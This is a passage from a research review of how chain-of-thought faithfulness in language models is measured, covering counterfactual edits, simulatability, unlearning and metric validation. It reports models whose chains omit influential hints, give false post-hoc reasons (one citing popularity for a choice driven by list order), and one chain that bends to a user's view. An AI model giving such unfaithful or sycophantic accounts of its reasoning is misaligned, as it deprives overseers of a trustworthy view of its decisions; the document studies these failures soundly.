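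In one problem, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and Qwen2.5-72B has to decide whether this implies that she wants them to enjoy the trip. It answered "neutral". When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", it switched to "contradiction" and cited "exultantly". In another problem, a man is sweeping the ground near a building, and the model has to decide whether he is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" moved it from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", and its explanation did not mention the colour.

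An older test takes only the insertions that changed the answer and counts how many of the inserted words appear in the explanations. As Siegel and colleagues point out, a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Scoring by correlation prevents this, because the model has to mention influential words more often than words with little effect.

Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions (these counts are invented):

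| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 6 | 4 |
| Answer unchanged | 9 | 81 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the phi coefficient. It multiplies the counts on each diagonal, subtracts one product from the other and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (6 × 81 − 4 × 9) / √(10 × 90 × 15 × 85) = 450 / 1,071 = 0.42

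Siegel and colleagues call this score the phi-CCT. It simplifies an earlier version that measured how much the answer probabilities shifted. Across their experiments, the simple score accounts for 92% of the variance in the earlier one, and it works for models whose probabilities aren't available.

Now suppose the tester asks for longer explanations, and the model mentions 9 of the 10 words that matter and 36 of the 90 that don't. The two rates rise from 60% and 10% to 90% and 40%. The gap between them is still 50 percentage points, but φ falls to 0.30. If half the insertions had changed the answer, the short and long explanations would both have scored 0.52. When few insertions change the answer, short explanations get a higher φ for the same gap. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

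To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of several lengths. They plot the two mention rates for each length and measure the area under the outer edge of the points. The two points in the invented example give an area of 0.825, where 0.5 means the mentions carry no information and 1 means they are perfect.

They tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models scored higher, and scores also rose with accuracy on the task. This trend is based on far more data than Matton and colleagues' ranking of three models, but the tasks were everyday ones that gave a good model no reason to conceal what influenced its answer. The program looks for the inserted word, so it can't tell a reason from a passing mention. It also reads the explanation the model writes after the edit, not the original one, so it doesn't test whether a reader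 of the original chain would have been warned.

### Predicting the answer from the chain

Counterfactual simulation does test that. A second model, the predictor, reads the original question, the answer and the chain, then predicts how the first model will answer an altered question. The tester runs the first model on the altered question to check the prediction. The tester doesn't have to list concepts or search for words, and the reasons in the chain can take any form.

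A predictor can also score well without using the chain if the task is easy. If the only edit to the Lindgren passages is from 1945 to 1947, any competent model will predict the answer "Sweden", even with a chain that makes no sense. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises the same problem for human predictors, who may rely on their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation.

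The usual control is to have the same predictor make each prediction again without the chain, with everything else the same. Only the improvement counts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the improvement by the room there was for it:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, this "normalized simulatability gain" is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, which means the explanations reduced the number of errors by 30%.

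They took their questions from tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. For example, a model might read a patient's details and decide whether the patient has heart disease. The altered question is another record from the same table that differs in at most two features, so the edits are realistic and small. The edits need to be small because, if the altered question is very different, the predictor has to guess what the model knows, and the stated reasoning is of little use.

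In a test with 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models and five predictors, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The normalized gain was 11.0% to 36.5%. Results were similar when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

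Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, so a predictor that relied on that principle would have been wrong.

Withholding the explanation removes the predictor's own knowledge from the score, but any sensible argument about heart disease might still help the predictor, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

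| Family | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped the predictors more than an outsider's did, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But an outsider's explanation produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was not specific to the model. The explanations may still be true, since two models that give the same answer may well use the same criteria. Self-knowledge is needed to explain only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the gain.

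### Training models to be predictable

If a tester can measure how well a chain predicts behaviour, a developer can train for it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this with two kinds of edit. In the first, they plant a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and remove it to make the altered question. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most.

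In each round of training, the model answers both questions, and a simulator reads the chain from the original question and predicts the answer to the altered one. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain to state what influenced it, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. The model then trains towards the chains that led to correct predictions and away from those that didn't. The method rewards the model for disclosing the professor's influence but doesn't discourage it from following the professor.

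A second simulator sees the answer but not the chain, as in Mayne and colleagues' control. Hase and Potts also keep only the related questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer. On these questions, a simulator that relies on its own knowledge of the subject will predict the model's answer wrongly.

On questions of logical entailment, training gpt-oss-120b raised the simulator's accuracy by 35 percentage points for planted cues but only 2 points for related questions. Before training, the simulator caught 12% of the cases in which the cue had changed the answer; after training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one chain about a wife who ate her husband's donut, the trained model first argues that this was wrong, then notes that the user disagrees and writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

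The 2-point gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because a simulator can also improve when the answers become more predictable. On two of the four sets of questions, the simulator without the chain also improved, and the chain did not account for the gain. On the entailment questions, the chain's own contribution rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

Training also helped less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored models by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator identified and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly did not flag. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Training on planted cues did not help with related questions. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence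 more than to report its reasons in general.

Planted cues are also becoming less useful as a test. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue no longer changes the answer, a chain that omits it can still be faithful.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for influences in ordinary conversations instead. Their system, CHIVE, comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme. It samples 30 model responses to each of several thousand real prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 picks out behaviour that seems odd. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses each time.

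In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The model gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing.

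On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone (0.5 is chance). Karvonen and colleagues then gave it one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. Its AUROC with these tools was between 0.808 and 0.812, so none of them helped.

The models in these main runs wrote no chain of thought. The researchers later asked two of them to explain their behaviour, and the explanations did not help any of five predictors either. Mayne and colleagues did find gains, but on tables of data such as patient records, which have a few labelled features and where the model's decision is usually sensible. CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, including mistakes, and a model that could identify the misleading parameter names as the cause of its mistake would probably not have made it. The gains on tables are therefore a poor guide to how well models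 can explain their errors.

After training, two models could judge such claims about themselves about as well as Opus 4.8 could from the same conversation. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. They found no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues infer from their own small gains. Models trained to write full explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

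A separate run used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on. The predictor's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.81 without reasoning, and Karvonen and colleagues think the visible chain may have helped. But the two runs contain different claims. A proper test would use the same claims and hide the chain from the predictor.

In one case from this run, the model's chain of thought gave a misleading reason for its choice. Asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

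In the other case, the user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, it portrayed the character as peace-seeking in 3 of 30. The model's memory of the real Wilson overrode the request, but 27 of the 30 chains contained nothing about how to portray him, so they gave readers neither a false reason for the portrayal nor any warning of the override.

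### Patient records

The same question has practical consequences when a model rejects someone. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studies systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A system that gives reasons for rejecting a patient should accept the patient if those reasons no longer hold.

To test this, one language model edits the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer apply, and another discards edits that are contradictory or unrealistic. The system then decides again. The score is the share of rejections that turn into acceptances.

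| System | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT, GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Direct decision, GPT-4.1, asked what would have to change | 57.7% |
| Direct decision, GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| Zero-shot matcher, GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

Even the best system kept rejecting about a third of the patients after its objections were removed. Some of these failures may be due to faulty edits. A clinician checked a sample of the edits and found about 80% of them valid. If that share holds for the best system, then of every 100 edits, 80 were valid and 65 changed the decision. If all 65 changes came from valid edits, the rate among valid edits is 65 / 80, or 81%. If all 20 invalid edits changed the decision, the rate is 45 / 80, or 56%. The corrected score is between these limits, so the errors in the edits matter more than most of the differences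 in the table.

A stated reason may have contributed to a decision even if changing the evidence for it leaves the decision the same. For example, a patient may fail two requirements, either of which is enough for a rejection. If the system names only one, meeting that requirement won't change the decision. The explanation was incomplete, and a patient who acts on it will still be rejected, just as if it had been false.

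The paper's own system, VERDICT, avoids the problem by having a solver make the decision instead of the language model. The model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and the solver computes the decision and the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. Within the logical version, making those changes always reverses the decision. This guarantee does not cover the translation, where the model can still misread the record.

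### Citations

A citation is a short explanation of the same kind, since it tells the reader which document an answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

A model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a supporting document may have drawn the answer from its training and then found a document that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. When they planted statements in documents, they found it in up to 57% of citations.

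That figure is now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed, but the distinction still matters. Jain and Vedam's later removal experiments test influence more directly, and they suggest that the passages models list do tend to affect their answers. To check a single citation, the tester still has to remove that document and ask the question again, allowing for other documents that contain the same fact.

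## What a consistency score shows about faithfulness

A consistency score shows how often a model writes similar text after an edit, but not whether that text reflects how the model reached its answer. The chain and the answer can each change or stay the same, and every combination has both a faithful and an unfaithful explanation. A well-designed test can rule out some of these explanations. Researchers have also begun to check measures of faithfulness, and most of the measures they tested performed poorly.

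### Reading a result

The table uses the Lindgren question. The relevant edit changes Sweden to Norway in passage B, and the irrelevant edit changes 1945 to 1947 in passage A. A chain counts as changed only if a fact or a step in the argument differs, not just the wording.

| Edit | Chain | Answer | A faithful explanation | An unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Changed | Changed | The model read "Norway", wrote it down and answered from what it had written | The model took "Norway" straight from the passage, and the chain only retells the passage |
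| Relevant | Changed | Same | The model noticed the conflict and trusted its memory, as the chain reports | The chain reasons to Norway, but the model answered from memory |
| Relevant | Same | Changed | The chain only describes a procedure, such as giving whatever country passage B names | The new fact reached the answer without going through the chain |
| Relevant | Same | Same | The chain already gave memory as its source, or the model misread the passage and recorded the misreading | The model used its memory, but the chain cites passage B |
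| Irrelevant | Changed | Changed | The year did matter to the model, and the chain shows how | The year affected the answer, but the chain gives another reason |
| Irrelevant | Changed | Same | The model reached Sweden by another route and recorded it | The model settled on Sweden first and then made up an argument |
| Irrelevant | Same | Changed | The chain leaves the question open, and the model guessed | The year affected the answer in a way the chain omits |
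| Irrelevant | Same | Same | The model used the facts in the chain, and the year was not one of them | The model remembered the answer and cited passages it had not used |

Chance can also explain any row in which something changed, so the tester needs repeated chains from the unaltered evidence.

In the invented Lindgren results, the model reaches Norway in its chain and answers Norway in 14 of the 20 runs after the relevant edit. This is the result a tester hopes for, but each of these chains may still only retell the passage. To check, a tester could keep one of the chains and change passage B again, this time to Denmark. An answer of Norway would then come from the chain, an answer of Denmark from the passage, and an answer of Sweden from memory.

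Two chains state that passage B gives Norway but still answer Sweden, citing the model's memory that Lindgren is Swedish. These chains may be entirely faithful, even though the model did not follow the evidence. If the stated reason is the real one, the model would still answer Sweden if passage B named Denmark or were missing, and it would probably answer with the passage's country for an invented novelist, about whom it has no memory. If the model answered Denmark for Lindgren, its memory could not be the whole reason it had not answered Norway.

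Three chains keep Sweden without comment. If they cite passage B for it, they misstate the evidence, but the model may have misread the passage because it expected to see Sweden. A misreading would be less likely if the model correctly copied the birthplace from passage B in a separate request, though it might read the passage differently when it only has to copy a word.

The last chain leads to Norway, but the model answers Sweden. The chain is at least incomplete, because it omits whatever made the model switch. One case in 20 may be a slip, and the tester would need more chains to find out how often such mismatches happen.

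The matches behind the 85% consistency score include the chain that contradicts its answer but exclude both chains that report the conflict. A higher score could therefore mean that more chains are faithful or that fewer are.

### The self-consistency argument

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this kind do not measure faithfulness at all. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

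1. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process behind the model's answer.
2. That process takes place inside the model.
3. Existing tests change the model's input and compare its outputs, without checking the explanation against anything inside the model.
4. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs. A model could even generate its answers and its explanations by pathways that share no parameters, and the two could still agree.
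5. A model that passes has therefore shown self-consistency, meaning that its outputs fit together, but not faithfulness.

They call self-consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness. To support the argument, they ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave very different results. This suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property. The tests could still measure faithfulness, since each might measure a different part of it.

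Parcalabescu and Frank also propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It masks parts of the input to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer, does the same for the explanation, and compares the two. In the Lindgren example, the word "Norway" might contribute a lot to the answer and almost nothing to the chain, which would lower the score. Parcalabescu and Frank describe CC-SHAP as only a small step closer to the model's internal process and class it as a measure of self-consistency too.

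The usual reply is that an intervention can rule out a particular failure without looking inside the model. If the answer and the chain came from separate pathways, replacing the chain would leave the answer unchanged. But when Li and colleagues put a stale chain in gpt-oss-20b's thinking, the model gave the chain's answer 69.4% of the time. This rules out complete separation in those cases. Tests that alter the chain still can't show that each written step matches a step in the model's computation, but premise 4 is less damaging to these tests than to ones that only compare outputs.

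The reply also depends on self-consistency being necessary, and Parcalabescu and Frank themselves weaken that claim by noting that a model could contradict itself while using shared parameters. For example, a model might rely on the passage in one run and on its memory in the next, and state its reason accurately both times. The answers would conflict, but both chains would be faithful. A tester should therefore not call a chain unfaithful only because another run contradicts it.

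### Omission and unfaithfulness

A chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this can be compression rather than unfaithfulness. A model's computation involves many processes at once, while a chain is a single sequence of text, so it has to leave some information out.

In one study, researchers gave three small models hints towards a different answer from the one the model had first given, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains did not acknowledge the hint, and those chains would count as unfaithful under the standard test. But when the researchers replaced them with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. This suggests that the chains had influenced the answers.

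They also separated the hint's direct effect from its indirect effect through the chain, much as the crossed design does for evidence. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but gave the model the chain it had written with the hint present. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on every set of questions, even though the chains did not acknowledge the hint.

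This is good evidence that the chains influenced the answers, but a chain can do that and still mislead its reader. A hint might lead the model to write a poor argument for option B, and that argument might then make the model more likely to choose B. The indirect effect would be large, but the reader would not learn that the hint had led the model to argue for B.

The comparison with compression has another weakness. A good summary drops the least important details, but Zaman and Srivastava counted only cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer, so the hint was not a minor detail. A chain that discusses every option but omits the hint that decided between them leaves out what an auditor most needs. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to disclose every critical factor, and these chains fail that standard even if the omission was not deceptive.

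Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* chains acknowledges the hint. They argue that its steady rise with *k* fits incomplete reporting better than occasional faithfulness. But the measure rises with *k* whenever chains sometimes acknowledge the hint. For 16 independent chains, it is 89% if each has a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, and 8% if each has a 0.5% chance. Different base rates could therefore produce both the steep curve for the professor's hint and the nearly flat ones for the other hints.

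The judge model that looked for acknowledgements was also unreliable. People agreed with only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported, and it found only 31% of the ones people identified. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. They concede that faithful@k can't distinguish a model that omits part of its reasoning from one that reasons along several routes and reports only one.

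Their narrower claim, that omitting a hint does not by itself prove unfaithfulness, still holds despite these objections. This is a reason to count omissions separately from false statements in a test that edits evidence. For example, a Lindgren chain that never mentions the year of publication omits something unimportant, but one that cites passage B for Sweden after the edit contains a false statement.

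### Models edited to reason differently

To check a measure of faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by giving two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. One copy receives the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

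A good measure should give the explanation that fits the copy a higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the average result over *N* pairs of explanations:

D = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

dᵢ is 1 if the measure gives the faithful explanation the higher score, 0.5 if it scores both the same and 0 if it gives the unfaithful one the higher score. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

The main editing method puts the new fact in the prompt, so it works like a change of evidence. The Lindgren example does not cover this case, because here the reasoning should change while the answer stays the same. A tester who looked only at answers would miss the effect.

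Filler Tokens, which replaces the chain of thought with dots and measures how far the answer's probability falls, was the best measure overall across four tasks. Results varied widely by task and model. In an earlier version of the paper, which counted ties as failures, Zaman and Srivastava reported that Filler Tokens scored the faithful explanation higher in 82.4% of fact-checking pairs for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28.0% for Gemma 2 9B. On questions that needed several reasoning steps, no measure did significantly better than chance for either model.

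Filler Tokens replaces the two explanations with dots, which leaves nearly the same text for both. The ranking then depends mostly on which explanation had made the model more confident in its answer. This may explain the measure's success, since a model may well be more confident after an explanation that fits its facts. But such confidence is not the dependence on the chain of thought that the measure is supposed to detect.

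The labels are also correct only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on an analogy task. So when a measure disagrees with the labels, the error may be in the labels.

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) obtained labels from tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have computed. Their benchmark contains 3,066 labelled chains from ten models and 13 tasks. Most faithfulness measures performed close to chance and got worse on longer chains. The best measure for whole chains reached an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A different measure did best on single steps, with an AUROC of 0.59.

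### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a chain does not delete the fact from the model's memory. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model's weights:

1. The model writes a chain, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. For one sentence, they train the model to make its content words less probable, with a penalty for other changes to the model's output.
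3. They ask the question again and have the model answer without a chain.
4. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model. If the answer changes after any of them, the chain counts as faithful.

They tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that each model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. After each round of unlearning, they checked 20 other questions from the same set as a control. On average, 94.8% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, depending on the model and the question set. Scores on a general knowledge test also hardly changed, so the unlearning was fairly precise.

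The table compares unlearning with the older method of inserting a mistake into the chain. It gives the share of questions on which the answer changed.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, unlearning | ARC-Challenge, mistake | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 16% | 31% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 31% | 71% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 32% | 48% | 30% |
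| Phi-3 mini | 39% | 28% | 22% | 50% |

Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer stays the same, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have reached it another way, or the chain may be unfaithful.

The figures could also be too high. A chain often includes a sentence that states the answer, and making that sentence less probable could change the model's answer even if the model hadn't used the earlier steps. A long chain gives researchers more chances to find a sentence whose unlearning changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues found that stronger unlearning went with more changed answers (a correlation of 0.935) and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also damages the model more, which could produce the same correlation.

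People were not good at identifying which steps influenced the answer. In a sample of 100 cases, the correlation between a step's measured influence and how strongly people thought it supported the answer was only 0.15. A tester therefore can't assume that the most convincing sentence in a chain is the one that most influenced the answer.

Unlearning is less useful when the evidence is in the prompt, because the model can still read the fact there. It could help with the Lindgren chains that give memory as the reason for keeping Sweden. If the model accepted Norway after unlearning Lindgren's birthplace, that would support the reason it gave.

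### Training towards one measure

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that improves on one measure of faithfulness also improves on others. They compared context-based measures, most of which corrupt the chain, with a weight-based measure that uses unlearning. For each question, they sampled several chains and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The experiment used three models, two sets of questions and six measures.

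Training on a context-based measure improved the weight-based score in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and question set. Training on the weight-based measure improved context-based scores in 24 of 30 combinations on one question set and 23 of 25 on the other. The two kinds of measure therefore seem related, although the gains were small. The largest average gain in the weight-based score from context-based training was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

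The four measures that corrupt the chain did not agree much better with one another. Training on one of them improved another in 45 of 72 combinations on one question set and 51 of 72 on the other, when chance alone would give about 36. Training models to respond to planted mistakes worsened their scores on paraphrased chains in 8 of 12 combinations. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrase measure rewards a model for keeping its answer, while the other three reward it for changing it.

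A model should respond to relevant edits to its evidence and ignore irrelevant ones. If developers train it only to respond to relevant edits, without training it to ignore irrelevant ones, it might respond to both, so testers should always report results for both kinds of edit.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no measure is a gold standard. Two measures that improve together may track the same property, but that property need not be faithfulness.

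### Comparison with human labels

Another check is to compare measures with human judgements. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did this with FaithCoT-Bench, a collection in which annotators labelled about 1,300 chains as faithful or unfaithful. One measure in the collection removes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the answer:

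S = (1/T) Σ |P(a | chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

T is the number of steps and a is the model's answer. A high value is supposed to mean that the chain is faithful, because the answer depends on its steps.

On 633 chains from two open models, the measure had an AUROC of 0.349, so it usually scored unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones. Calling every chain with a wrong answer unfaithful gave 0.696. A judge model that read the same chains reached 0.771, but it was much less accurate when the chain's answer was wrong.

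Angdembay and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the reversal. A model that can solve a problem can work out a missing step again, so removing the step has little effect. A model justifying an answer it could not have reached by itself may need every sentence of the justification. Among chains with correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for those that annotators called faithful and 0.405 for those they called after-the-fact justifications.

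Human labels are also an imperfect record of the model's reasoning, because annotators can't see inside the model and may have been more suspicious of chains that led to wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on chains where a hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to correct but the model didn't mention the hint. The measure again tended to rate these chains as more faithful than the ones that counted as genuine, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for the two models. But the chains that counted as genuine came from problems the models could solve without help, where removing a step should have little effect, so the result supports their explanation of the measure more than it shows which chains were faithful.

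### When measuring a chain changes its effect

A model may also detect a change to its chain and stop relying on it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested this with 256 additions of three-digit numbers. They gave gpt-oss-20b chains in a fixed format, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed one digit in a step, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541.

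On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the final sum, it followed the altered number only about half the time. This suggests that the model often doesn't use its written steps.

Another experiment on the middle addition makes that conclusion doubtful. The researchers ran the model on other additions with unaltered chains and recorded its attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it read an altered chain.

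| Attention pattern | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from runs with unaltered chains | 73.3% |
| Fixed, from runs with altered chains | 14.7% |

The last row is a control showing that fixing the attention pattern does not alone make the model follow the altered number. The model appears to have detected the error and shifted its attention away from it. The 21.1% figure may be a large underestimate of how much the model depends on the step in a normal run.

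Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after the alteration and read 60 of the continuations. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer, and in the remaining 23.3% it reached the right answer by inventing an extra step or ignoring its reasoning. They classify the last group as visible justification and therefore unfaithful. The corrections are harder to interpret, because the model may have found the error by checking the step or because the step conflicted with an answer it already had.

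The experiment covers one simple task, and forcing a model to use attention patterns from other problems puts it in an unnatural state. The experiment still gives good reason not to treat a small effect from an altered chain as proof that the model does not use its reasoning. Tests that let the model write a new chain from altered evidence avoid this problem because no one edits the chain. The model may still detect that the evidence conflicts with its memory, and so treat it differently.

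### What a report of the test must state

A reader who learns only that a model's reasoning was "85% consistent" can't tell whether that is good or bad. To judge the claim, the reader needs the following:

- The edits, with the original and altered text, who or what made them, and how many the tester rejected.
- The expected change in the chain and the answer for each edit, and whether the tester wrote it down before sampling.
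- The sampling details: model version, temperature, length limit, number of questions and number of chains for each. The report should also state whether the text is a raw chain or a summary, and what happened to unfinished chains.
- The matching rule, including the embedding model and cut-off or the judge's full instructions. Rates from different methods aren't comparable, as Young found.
- The baseline, which means the match rates with no edit and after an irrelevant edit, with intervals that allow for several chains sharing a question.
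- The answer changes, counted together with the chain changes. If a report states only that 15 of 20 chains and 14 of 20 answers changed, the number of cases where one changed without the other could be anywhere from 1 to 11.
- The claim that the tester draws from the result.

The claim should be no broader than the experiment allows:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's answers follow the evidence | Answers change as expected after relevant edits and stay the same after irrelevant ones |
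| The chains respond to the evidence | The predicted step changes more often after relevant edits than after irrelevant ones |
| The chain influences the answer | A different chain changes the answer while the evidence stays the same |
| The evidence affects the answer only through the chain | New evidence leaves the answer unchanged while the chain stays the same |
| The chain helps a reader predict the model's behaviour | Predictions are more accurate with the chain than without it |
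| The chain describes the model's internal process | Measurements inside the model agree with the chain, using a method that works on cases where the process is known |

The counts in the Lindgren example would support the claim that, on this question, the model usually used the altered passage and recorded the new country in its chain. To test whether the chain influenced the answer, the tester would also have to give the model the same passages with a different chain.
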